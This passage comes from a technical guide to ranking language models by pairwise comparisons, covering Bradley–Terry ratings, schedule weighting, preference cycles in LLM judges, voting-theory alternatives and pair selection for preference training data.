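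In another simulation, seven models played 2,000 battles on a sparse comparison graph, and four were ranked in the wrong position. With a dense graph, the order was correct. The simulated votes followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the errors came from having too few links. Singh and colleagues warn that retiring models could disconnect the real graph, but they did not show that this had happened.

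Arena now publishes a list of retired models. Battles against these models had always counted towards the scores, and since August 2025 Arena has also included them in its displayed vote totals.

### Weighting votes by how rare their pair is

The standard correction for an uneven schedule gives more weight to votes on rarely drawn pairs. If π is the probability of drawing the pair, Chiang and colleagues choose the ratings that maximise

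$$\sum_{\text{votes}} \frac{1}{\pi_{ij}} \log P(\text{winner beats loser})$$

If the site draws one pair a tenth as often as another, that pair gets a tenth as many votes, and each vote gets ten times the weight. With enough votes, the ratings come out as they would if every pair had been equally likely. The weights stop changes in how often pairs are drawn from moving the ratings, but they do not make the Bradley–Terry formula fit any better.

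In the four-model example, suppose 98% of the votes are split equally among A–D, B–C and C–D, and the other 2% equally among the remaining three pairs. An unweighted fit puts A about 140 points ahead of B. With inverse weights, the lead shrinks to about 9 points, close to the 14 points implied by A's 52% win rate against B.

The cost is a large increase in variance. Each vote on a rare pair now weighs 49 times as much as a vote on a common one, so a few lucky votes can move the ratings a long way. A common approximation for the number of evenly spread votes that would be equally precise is

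$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

where *w* is the weight of each vote. For this schedule, 10,000 votes are worth only about 780, and the standard errors are roughly three and a half times as large as with an even schedule. Arena introduced an improved version of the weighting in July 2025 and reported wider confidence intervals and more ties as a result.

If the evaluator never draws a pair, π is zero for that pair and there are no votes to reweight. With votes on only A–D, B–C and C–D, the ratings fit all three win rates perfectly under any weights, so A stays 164 points ahead. Arena's claim that reweighting keeps its scores unbiased therefore cannot hold in general, because a retired model is never compared with a new one, and two unreleased models are never compared with each other.

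Weighting also cannot update old votes. It may increase their influence, since a pair compared a few hundred times in 2023 counts as much as one with thousands of recent votes. Even when every pair has equal weight, the ratings still depend on which models are on the list. If a developer adds ten close variants of one model, every other model's rating depends much more on its results against that family.

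### When early results decide who gets more votes

Adaptive pairing can bias a rating even when the Bradley–Terry formula is exactly right. Suppose a new model is as good as its opponent, so its true win rate is 50%. The evaluator collects one vote, stops if the new model loses, and collects a second vote if it wins. The recorded win rate is 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time, and 100% a quarter of the time, which averages to 37.5%.

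A leaderboard that shows its leading models more often can underrate new models on average, because a model that starts with lucky wins gets more votes to correct its rating than one that starts with unlucky losses. If a leaderboard gives each new model 20 votes and then 80 more only to those that won at least half, a model equal to its opponents will have an average recorded win rate of 46.5% instead of 50%, which is about 24 Elo points too low. With 1,000 votes at first and 4,000 more for the models that did well, the error falls to about 3.5 points.

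Giving extra votes to models that start badly has the opposite effect, because the extra votes dilute unlucky starts but not lucky ones. A rule based only on the number of votes so far causes neither error.

Inverse weighting helps with the table of win rates. Chiang and colleagues divide each result by the probability of drawing its pair at that moment, which makes the estimate correct on average even if earlier votes influenced that probability. But the probability has to stay above zero, so no model can be dropped altogether. For ratings, their guarantee applies only with many votes. With few votes, it is safer to give every new model the same minimum number of votes before any result affects its schedule.

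### How well the Bradley–Terry model fits in practice

In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the formula on eight sets of real results, including chess, tennis, the strategy game StarCraft, and 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena. They split each set at random and fitted ratings to one half. On the other half, they fitted a new Bradley–Terry model and checked whether adding the two players' earlier ratings as extra predictors improved it. If only the rating gap matters, these predictors should not help.

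Tests rejected the Bradley–Terry model on all eight datasets. The evidence is weaker for Chatbot Arena, where the standard test detected no misfit and the researchers had to construct different predictors. With those predictors, the test gave a result that would occur by chance about once in 1,000 times. With so many votes, even a small misfit can produce such a result, so the test does not show that the errors are large.

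Tang and colleagues then compared how well Elo and more flexible methods predict the next result. One of the flexible methods gives each player several numbers, so it can represent cycles, and another records a separate win rate for every pair. The table gives the average prediction error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual result. Lower scores are better, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.693.

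| Data | Games per player | Elo | Several numbers per player | Separate rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Hearthstone, a card game (27 types of deck) | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

They explain this by splitting the prediction error into two parts. Even the best possible ratings would make some error, which is larger for a simple model. Learning the ratings from limited data adds further error, which is larger for a complex model. This second part dominates when there are few games per player, so Elo predicts best. With many games, a more flexible method can do better, as it did for Hearthstone. On Chatbot Arena the three methods predict almost equally well, so there is little reason there to abandon ratings as a way to predict results.

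A rating system can predict results well on average and still rank players in the wrong order. Tang and colleagues prove that if every pair is equally likely to meet, a Bradley–Terry fit with unlimited data ranks players by their average win rate. This order is correct whenever a better player does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. If some pairs meet more often than others, the order can be wrong even when that condition holds, as in the four-model example.

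### Checks an evaluator can run

An evaluator can test how much the schedule affects a ranking by dividing each vote's weight by the number of votes on its pair, so that every pair counts equally, and then refitting the ratings. LMArena's published code includes a similar reweighting option. If a model's rating changes by much more than its standard error, the schedule probably matters. Pairs with few votes should be left out or given more votes first, because the reweighting magnifies their noise.

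Leaving out one opponent at a time shows whether a rating depends on a single unusual matchup. For twenty models, this means twenty refits, each without any of the votes that involve one of the models. Some movement is normal because there is less data. If a fraction *f* of a model's information comes from the missing opponent and its rating has a standard error *s*, chance should move the rating by about

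$$s\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}$$

If a model's rating has a standard error of 5 points, and removing its games against one opponent discards a tenth of the information behind that rating, chance alone would typically shift the rating by about 1.7 points. A shift of 10 points would suggest that this opponent's results do not fit the rest. If the removal leaves the model unconnected to the rest of the comparison graph, its rating depended entirely on that opponent.

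The most direct check is to predict results for pairs that were left out of the fit. Tang and colleagues split votes at random, so most pairs of chatbots appear in both halves. To test on unseen pairs, the evaluator should instead remove every vote on a chosen pair, fit the ratings to the rest, and compare the predicted win rate with the observed one. The remaining comparisons must still form a connected graph.

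In the four-model example with votes on A–D, B–C and C–D, the ratings predict that A will beat C 86% of the time. If A wins only 70% of 100 votes on A–C, with a standard error of 4.6 points, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A single pair can still differ from its prediction by luck, so the evaluator should repeat this test for many pairs and group the errors by rating gap. If favourites win less often than predicted at large gaps, as strong chess players do, the evaluator can give less weight to pairs with distant ratings. If the errors instead cluster around particular models, reporting those models' direct win rates beside their ratings is more informative than adjusting the ratings.

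## Non-transitive preferences and rankings that do not fit

If prediction errors cluster around particular models, those models may form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Any ranking of the three gets at least one pair wrong. Most mismatches between a ranking and the results are less serious, and an evaluator who mistakes them for cycles may discard a usable ranking.

### Gaps that do not add up

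Real win rates can give a clear order even when they break the rule that rating gaps add up. In the four-model example, they broke this rule, but an even schedule would still have ranked all the models correctly.

Ratings can misrank models even when every pair plays equally often. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player games in which this can happen. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. There is no cycle, and A is the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other model more often than not. But A wins 55% of its comparisons overall and B wins 67.5%, so a Bradley–Terry fit puts B about 63 Elo points above A.

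Whether that order is wrong depends on what the ranking is for. A company deciding whether to replace B with A should go by their head-to-head result, but someone who wants the model that does best against the whole field has a reason to prefer B.

### How consistent judges produce a cycle

Nobody has to be confused for a cycle to appear. Take three judges, each of whom cares about one quality and ranks three models accordingly:

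| The judge cares about | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Even when three judges each rank A, B and C consistently, their majority preferences can form a cycle, with two preferring A to B, two preferring B to C, and two preferring C to A. If 60% of judges divide equally among these three rankings and the other 40% choose at random, each majority in the cycle is exactly 60%. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three majorities, so if all judges are consistent, at least one majority in a three-way cycle must be 67% or below.

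One judge with one standard can also produce a cycle if the quality of each model's answers varies. *Intransitive Machines* (2018) points out that "longer than" can't form a cycle among three sticks, but "longer more often than" can. Suppose A's answers are equally likely to deserve 2, 4 or 9 points, B's 1, 6 or 8, and C's 3, 5 or 7. All three models average 5 points. If the scores are independent, A beats B in five of the nine combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five.

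An LLM judge may also apply different standards on different occasions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that some apparent incoherence in a language model's choices comes from pooling several individually coherent orderings.

### What a cycle does to ratings

Suppose model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. With 100 comparisons of each pair, every model wins 100 of its 200 comparisons, so all three get the same rating. The fitted ratings then predict a 50% win rate for every pair, which is ten percentage points off.

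Now suppose the evaluator collects 800 comparisons of A with B and 100 of each other pair. A wins 480 against B and 40 against C, or 520 in total. C wins 100 of its 200 comparisons, which puts its rating exactly halfway between the other two. If *d* is the gap between A and B, the fit has to satisfy

$$\frac{800}{1+e^{-d}} + \frac{100}{1+e^{-d/2}} = 520$$

The solution is *d* = 0.332, or about 58 Elo points. A therefore leads B by 58 points and C by 29, although C beats A 60% of the time. If the evaluator gives the 800 comparisons to B and C instead, B comes first, so the schedule alone determines which model leads. Weighting every pair equally makes the ratings equal, but equal ratings wrongly predict an even split for every pair.

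### Cycles in LLM judges' verdicts

Xu and colleagues also looked for cycles among the 20 models that they used to test SWIM, with two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. For four sets of three models, they measured how often the verdicts on a single prompt failed to fit any order:

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
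| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| A strong one and two similar ones | 6.0% | 22.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Two similar ones and a weak one | 4.0% | 22.9% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Three similar ones | 8.4% | 20.9% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

The main rates, 4–8% for the stronger judge and 21–23% for the weaker one, include more than cycles. Xu and colleagues treated any preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. If A tied with B and B tied with C but A beat C, they counted a violation, although these preferences do not form a cycle. Without the tie band, almost all remaining violations are full cycles, and the rate is below 3% for both judges.

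The weaker judge's high rate therefore mostly reflects a lack of clear preferences. For more than 96% of prompts, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. Averaging the two orders then gave preferences close enough to 50% to count as ties.

Sensitivity to answer order also explains most of the stronger judge's violations of transitivity. In the set of three similar models, the judge's verdicts on 217 prompts all stayed the same when the answers were swapped, and only one of those prompts produced a violation, compared with 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues argue that inconsistent criteria are a second cause, but one prompt in 217 is weak evidence for that in this set.

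Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering made its verdicts less sensitive to order but also less transitive. The number of prompts with stable verdicts rose from 217 to 301, while transitivity violations rose from 68 to 153 and full cycles from 23 to 47. A checklist of criteria reduced violations only from 68 to 64. Evaluators should therefore measure order sensitivity and cycles separately, since a change of prompt can improve one and worsen the other.

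Xu and colleagues found no full cycles among the 20 models when they averaged the verdicts over all 805 prompts. One cycle appeared when they replaced the average of four judgments per comparison with a single judgment that saw the two responses in random order. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat then beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. This cycle is probably noise, since it does not appear when the four judgments are averaged.

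The averaged gaps still did not add up exactly. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were level, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should have done the same. It actually won 72% of the time, a difference of 33 Elo points. If each result were an independent count of 805 wins and losses, the standard error of that difference would be about 23 points, so this example is suggestive at most.

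The choice of baseline nevertheless changed the rankings. Xu and colleagues took each of the 20 models in turn as the fixed opponent and ranked the models by their win rates against it. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. Between any two rankings, an average of 61% kept their place, so about eight models moved. These changes may be small, since four swaps between neighbours are enough to move eight models, but they can still change which model comes first.

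The stronger judge's violations of transitivity are most common among similar models, a pattern Xu and colleagues confirmed across all 6,840 ordered sets of three. This is the most awkward finding for an evaluator who pairs models by closeness, because that method sends most of the votes to the pairs where the Bradley–Terry model is least reliable. The damage is limited if the cycles are weak. If each model in a cycle beats the next 52% of the time rather than 60%, the lopsided schedule of 800, 100 and 100 comparisons creates a gap of 11 Elo points instead of 58. Keeping the vote counts even among neighbouring models removes most of the remaining gap.

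### Why another study reports 68%

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that 67.96% of answers show non-transitivity with the judge Qwen2.5-Max. This does not contradict the lower rates, which measure something different. For each prompt, they link every losing answer to the answer that beat it, and link the two in both directions if the verdict depends on the order in which the answers are shown. They then look for groups in which a chain of links leads from any answer to any other. Every answer in such a group counts as non-transitive, unless all of them are tied.

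A single odd verdict can greatly inflate this measure. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers in order, except that the last beats the first. All seven answers then belong to one group, so the rate is 100%, although only 5 of the 35 possible sets of three contain a cycle.

Yu and colleagues also propose a way to reduce cycles in judges trained on another judge's verdicts. They order the answers in each cyclic group by number of wins and delete the verdicts that contradict this order, which leaves about 80% of the training data. In a small model trained on verdicts from Qwen2.5-Max, the filtering cut the share of answers in cyclic groups from 64.28% to 50.50%, but agreement with human judges rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Consistency is a weak guide to accuracy, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle.

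### Human votes

In human votes, the clearest misfit involves closely related models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models. It estimated that the rating gap between two related models would have to be 1.37 times as large to match the votes between them if they are versions of one model, 1.26 times if they are two sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 times if they are other models from the same developer.

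Llama 3 70B, for instance, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models imply only 60.3%. In Elo terms, the direct lead is 105 points and the implied lead is 73. A likely reason is that near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so votes between them depend on the few details that differ. Bakshi and colleagues can't rule out other explanations, such as differences among voters. A smaller set of votes on newer models suggests the same pattern, but less precisely.

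This matters to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 votes directly comparing two models brought the typical error in the win rate down to 3 percentage points, and more votes would reduce it further. Votes comparing the models with other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, no matter how many the evaluator collected.

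Near-copies of a model cause another problem when voters see three answers at once, as they sometimes do on Inclusion Arena. Bakshi and colleagues gave four LLM judges a choice of three answers and found that a near-copy takes votes mainly from the model it resembles. When a near-copy was present, the odds between that model and an outsider shifted by the equivalent of about 17 Elo points. Most of this shift disappeared when the researchers compared choices prompt by prompt, so some of it probably arises because near-copies do well and badly on the same prompts.

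None of these effects requires a cycle, and the evidence for cycles in human votes is much weaker. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that in an earlier set of Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner among the selected models, but the pairwise results did not fit a total order. However, those results are observed proportions, and chance can easily reverse the result for a close pair.

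Non-transitive results can appear by chance when a sample has too few games. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play 31,472 games of Werewolf, a party game about hidden roles. The complete results contained no cycles, but random samples of 1,000 games contained about two on average, so a study of that size would probably have reported that the game was non-transitive.

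### Where cycles arise in games

Games such as StarCraft have cycles, which may be concentrated at certain levels of skill. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) examined nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II. For most of the games, they generated about 1,000 programs of varying strength, including some designed to lose, and recorded how each program did against every other.

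Czarnecki and colleagues measure cycles by imagining a game in which two people each secretly pick a program, and the person whose program beats the other's wins. If one program beats all the others, both people should always pick it. If the best programs beat one another in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, the safest policy is to pick among them at random. Czarnecki and colleagues put the programs this policy uses into a first cluster, remove them, and repeat the process with the rest. A cluster with one program means there is no cycle at that level, while a large cluster means many programs counter one another.

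The clusters were largest in the middle of the strength range and shrank towards both ends, forming the shape of a spinning top. Very strong programs have few weaknesses that an opponent with a particular style can exploit, and very weak ones lose to almost every opponent. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same peak in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Some of that peak may exist because more people play at a middling level.

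Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that long games contain enormous cycles. Players can use their early moves to signal who they are and then win or lose according to a script. In Go, this allows a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. But nobody who is trying to win would play such strategies, so the proof is weak evidence of how often ordinary competitors form cycles.

If leaderboards behaved like these games, cycles would be more common among mid-ranked models than among the top ones, and a company looking for the single best model would rarely encounter a cycle. The evidence from Xu and colleagues doesn't settle whether they do, because the study measured how similar the models were, not how high they ranked.

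### Ratings with two numbers

One remedy is to give each model a second number. In the disc decomposition that Bertrand and colleagues propose, model *i* has the numbers *u* and *v*, and

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i v_j - v_i u_j)}}$$

If every *v* is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model with *u* as the rating. If the *v* values are positive but differ, the expression in brackets equals

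$$v_i v_j\left(\frac{u_i}{v_i} - \frac{u_j}{v_j}\right)$$

The ratio *u*/*v* then gives the order, and *v* controls how one-sided a model's results are. This handles the example in which A beats both rivals 55% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. A gets the highest ratio because it beats both rivals, and a small *v* because its wins are narrow.

The formula can also represent a cycle. If three models are equally spaced around a circle of radius 0.68 centred on zero, on a plot of *u* against *v*, the formula gives each model a 60% chance of beating the next. Bertrand and colleagues prove that a single cycle runs through all the models if the tightest convex outline around them contains the zero point. If the zero point lies outside the outline, the models have a clear order.

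A larger table of win rates may need several such layers added together. At most one can be transitive, so the evaluator checks whether the largest layer is transitive.

Wang and colleagues used this method to compare their own site, Inclusion Arena, with Chatbot Arena, keeping only pairs with more than 2,000 comparisons. On their plots, the *v* values for Inclusion Arena lie close to 1, while those for Chatbot Arena are more spread out. They conclude that ordinary ratings suit Inclusion Arena better. But they don't quantify the difference or test whether chance explains it, and the two sites have different models and users.

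Two-number ratings double the number of quantities to estimate and don't produce a ranking when the models form a cycle. They also seem to improve predictions of human votes very little. Bakshi and colleagues tried a related method that can represent cycles, and it reduced overall prediction error by at most about 0.02% and made predictions worse for pairs missing from its data. Tang and colleagues had also found no advantage on Chatbot Arena.

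### Rankings from voting theory

Voting theorists have studied cycles for much longer than AI evaluators have. Copeland's method gives a model one point for each rival that it beats in a majority of votes and half a point for each tie. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) applies a similar count to the verdicts of LLM judges and traces the idea to the thirteenth-century writer Ramon Llull. Copeland's method always ranks a Condorcet winner first, but it ignores the size of each win, so a few votes can move a model several places. It also needs results for every pair.

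A Borda score is a model's average win rate against all the others. It uses the size of each win and is easy to explain. But when every pair of models plays equally often, it gives the same order as Bradley–Terry ratings, so it too can rank a Condorcet winner second.

Soft Condorcet Optimization, which did well in the 2026 comparison by Lanctot and colleagues, looks for ratings whose order contradicts as few votes as possible. It uses a smooth approximation of that count so that a computer can improve the ratings step by step. One surprising vote can add only a limited amount to the total, whereas the Bradley–Terry penalty for a surprise has no upper limit, but the gaps between ratings no longer predict win rates. If every vote counts equally, the ratings also depend on the schedule.

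A maximal lottery is based on a game in which two people each secretly pick a model. It assigns each model the probability that a player following the safest strategy would pick it. A Condorcet winner gets 100%, and three models in an even cycle get a third each.

| Method | A beats B and C 55%, B beats C 90% | Even cycle at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry or Borda, even schedule | B, A, C | Three-way tie |
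| Copeland | A, B, C | Three-way tie |
| Disc decomposition | A, B, C | Correct win rates but no order |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | A, B, C | Three orders fit equally well |
| Maximal lottery | A gets 100% | A third each |

Lotteries can give odd results when a cycle is uneven. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. A has the highest average win rate, at 60%, but the lottery gives A and B a 20% chance each and C a 60% chance. C gets the largest share because it beats A, which is a tempting pick for its strength against B. This makes sense for someone choosing a strategy against a clever opponent, but a company choosing a chatbot has no such opponent.

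Small errors in win rates can also have large effects on the lottery. If A beats each of B and C 51% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A gets all the probability. If A's win rate against B falls to 49%, B gets all of it.

### Duplicate models and hostile tasks

The main advantage of a lottery is that adding copies of one model does not change the other models' shares. In the even cycle, suppose the developer of C enters three more copies of C. B beats C, so B's average win rate rises from 50% to 56%, while A's falls from 50% to 44%. B now leads the Borda, Bradley–Terry and Copeland rankings, although neither A nor B has changed. In the lottery, A and B keep a third each, and the four copies of C share the remaining third. A second rating does not by itself protect against duplicates. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that adding copies can manipulate mElo,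 an earlier extension of Elo that can represent cycles.

David Balduzzi and colleagues introduced Nash averaging in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) to get the same protection for both models and tasks. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes it as a rediscovery of maximal lotteries that extends them to any two-player zero-sum game. An opponent picks tasks to keep scores low, and the method ranks models by their average scores on those tasks.

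Suppose two models have these scores:

| | Coding | Writing | Faulty task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 40 | 10 |
| Y | 50 | 60 | 15 |

With one coding task and one writing task, the opponent picks coding 40% of the time, and both models score 56. If the benchmark has nine copies of the coding task and one writing task, the ordinary averages are 76 for X and 51 for Y. Nash averaging divides the 40% among the nine copies, so both models still score 56.

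If somebody adds the faulty task, on which both models nearly always fail, the opponent picks only that task. Y then beats X by 15 to 10, and the coding and writing results no longer matter. One bad task hardly affects the ordinary averages, which are 70 for X and 48 for Y over all eleven tasks. Nash averaging makes it hard to skew a ranking by adding many copies of a task, but it lets someone control the ranking by adding a single very hard one.

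Ignoring copies also has a drawback when no one is cheating. If nine in ten users ask for help with code, a test set in which nine tasks in ten are coding tasks reflects demand, and Nash averaging discards that information. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes control away from the user and works best with a diverse set of models and tasks. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* warns that the method may base its evaluation on just a few tasks even when plenty of data is available.

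Game Arena uses a softened form of equilibrium-based rating for Werewolf. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues expected an ordinary Nash equilibrium to concentrate on the single role that best separated the models, which would have made the ratings sensitive to noise in that role. They therefore chose an equilibrium that spreads the weight as widely as possible, and they moved uncertain comparisons towards 50%. The resulting order matched those from Elo ratings, Copeland scores and the Ranked Pairs voting method.

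### When one ranking is good enough

That agreement is part of a strong case for keeping a single ranking. Xu and colleagues found no cycles in their averaged results, and the full set of Werewolf games had none. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected Chatbot Arena's ratings for related models, ratings moved by 2.2 Elo points on average, and none moved by more than 8. About 89% of the votes compared unrelated models, and the ordinary formula worked well for those.

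A ranking also helps people choose a model. Someone considering twenty models cannot read all 190 pairwise win rates, and a slightly wrong order near the middle of the list will rarely change their decision. The remedies for cycles all have definite drawbacks, while the cycles themselves are mostly weak or unproven.

The case is weaker when a decision depends on one pair, and it fails when different groups of users want different things. In the example with accuracy, clarity and brevity, a combined ranking hides three clear orders, and publishing a ranking for each quality removes the cycle. For most leaderboards, separate rankings for coding, writing and other uses are probably a better response to cycles than a new formula. They don't remove every misfit, though. Bakshi and colleagues let ratings vary across 20 topics and still found unusually decisive votes between related models.

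### Testing for a cycle

Before choosing a method, the evaluator should check whether a cycle exists. With LLM judges, the first step is to have the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and to record a tie when the verdict changes, because unstable verdicts produce most of the apparent cycles.

For any three models, the evaluator can then add up the log-odds around the loop:

$$L = \ln\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} + \ln\frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}} + \ln\frac{p_{CA}}{1-p_{CA}}$$

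Here *p* with the subscript *AB* is the share of votes that A wins against B. If the gaps add up, *L* is zero apart from chance, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\sum \frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

with one term for each pair. In the even cycle with 100 votes per pair, *L* is 1.22 and its standard error is 0.35, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But a large *L* does not prove a cycle. In the example where A narrowly beats both rivals and B beats C 90% of the time, *L* is 2.20, even though a clear order exists.

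An evaluator can confirm a cycle by testing each of its three majorities separately and accepting the cycle only if all three pass. With a 5% risk of a false positive in each test, an 80% chance of confirming a cycle whose majorities are all 60% takes about 240 votes per pair. Majorities of 55% take nearly 1,000 votes per pair, and majorities of 52% take about 6,000. Few evaluators can collect enough votes to confirm weak cycles, which is another reason not to redesign a leaderboard around them.

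Searching many sets of three models will turn up some cycles by chance. If three models are equal and each pair gets an odd number of votes, two of the eight equally likely patterns of majorities are cycles. Twenty equal models would therefore show about 285 cycles among their 1,140 sets of three. To allow for this, the evaluator can fit Bradley–Terry ratings, use them to generate 1,000 artificial sets of votes with the same schedule, and count the cycles in each. If the real data contain more cycles than 95% of the artificial sets, ratings and chance together explain the data poorly. The evaluator should then collect new votes on the most suspicious models, because the votes that revealed a cycle are likely to exaggerate it.

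If the real data show no excess of cycles and the loop sums are near zero, Bradley–Terry ratings are the best choice. If the gaps do not add up but the models can still be ordered, the evaluator can keep the ranking, give every pair equal weight, and publish direct win rates for the pairs that fit badly. A confirmed cycle among a few neighbours calls for a shared rank and a small table of their results against each other. If the cycle disappears when the evaluator separates the votes by type of prompt or user, separate rankings are the best choice. Replacing the single ranking with pairwise win rates makes sense only when strong cycles run through much of the table and splitting the votes does not remove them.

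## Choosing pairs of responses for preference training data

An evaluator who ranks models compares the same few models repeatedly. Developers who collect preference data for training instead take a prompt, generate some responses, ask a person or an LLM judge which of two is better, and move on to the next prompt. Each response usually appears in only one comparison. With one pair for each of 60,000 prompts, the comparison graph consists of 60,000 separate links, so the votes alone cannot place all the responses on one scale. Developers don't need that scale, because their aim is a trained model that handles prompts and responses outside the dataset. A comparison is therefore worth collecting only if it provides information about other comparisons.

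### From recorded choices to a trained model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, called the reward. Developers fit the model to the recorded choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, using rewards in place of ratings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Only the differences between responses to the same prompt matter, so developers cannot use these choices to tell whether a good response to one prompt is better than a good response to another.

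The developer then uses reinforcement learning. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It trains the language model on the pairs themselves and uses this quantity as the reward:

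$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the probability the language model now gives the response, π_ref is the probability it gave before this training, and β is a constant. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely.

### Why an even match can teach nothing

In a tournament, an even match gives the most information about a rating gap. But evenness alone is a poor way to choose training pairs for a reward model, because two copies of the same response are as even as a pair can be, and comparing them is useless for training.

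*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a pair that is almost as bad. A prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative, and the two responses are "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Choosing between them shows at most which wording people prefer, while choosing between "positive" and "Neutral." shows how they read the comment.

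The mathematics is simplest if the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe a response. Accuracy and length would be natural examples, although the features inside a real reward model have no such plain meaning. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, write the Fisher information about the weights as

$$I = \sum_{\text{pairs}} (\phi_1-\phi_2)(\phi_1-\phi_2)^{\top}\, p(1-p)$$

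where φ is the list of a response's features and *p* is the chance that the first response wins. For ratings, only *p*(1 − *p*) varies from pair to pair. Here the features also have to differ, and for two near-identical responses that part of the product is close to zero.

With a single feature, the two requirements pull against each other. Let *w* be the feature's weight and *z* the difference between the two responses, so the reward gap is *t* = *wz*. The information about *w* is

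$$z^2\,p(1-p) = \frac{t^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Since *w* is fixed, the best pair maximises *t*²*p*(1 − *p*). The logarithm of that expression is 2 ln *t* + ln *p* + ln(1 − *p*), and *p* changes with *t* at the rate *p*(1 − *p*), so the slope is

$$\frac{2}{t} + (1-p) - p = \frac{2}{t} - (2p-1)$$

The slope is zero when *t*(2*p* − 1) = 2. The solution is *t* = 2.40, which makes *p* 0.917. In the most informative pair, then, the better response wins about 92% of the time. (This is the same calculation that gave 417 Elo points as the best step for measuring a long distance through intermediate models.)

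| Better response wins | Information relative to the best pair |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 55% | 2% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 75% | 52% |
| 85% | 87% |
| 92% | 100% |
| 97% | 80% |
| 99% | 48% |

Careless judging lowers the ideal win rate for the better response in a pair, because a surprising vote may just be a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, however large the gap between the two responses. Under that assumption, the ideal win rate is about 84%.

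With several features, an even match can be very informative. Suppose people value accuracy and brevity equally, with a weight of 1 on each, and one response is three units more accurate but three units less brief. The predicted win rate is 50%, but the vote is direct evidence of how people trade accuracy against brevity. It provides 3² × 0.25 = 2.25 units of information about the difference between the two weights, while the best single-feature pair provides 0.44 units about its weight. Pairs of similar responses should be avoided, but a predicted win rate near 50% is not enough to identify them.

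### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. They fitted several reward models, each to a different random resample of the choices. To select new pairs for people to compare, they drew many pairs of clips, had every reward model predict the winner, and chose the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation and found that it impaired performance in some tasks. *S-EPOA* (2024), a paper on robot learning, suggests a reason by proving that selection by disagreement tends to pick clips with similar total rewards, which people often cannot tell apart.

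Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind use an ensemble to choose response pairs for training language models. They attach 100 small ensemble members to a reward model and generate 16 responses to each prompt. Of the 120 possible pairs, they choose the one whose predicted win probability varies most across the ensemble. Every member gives near-identical responses similar scores, so this rule avoids pairing them. In their test, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters needed fewer than 20,000 preference labels to match the results an offline method achieved with 200,000.

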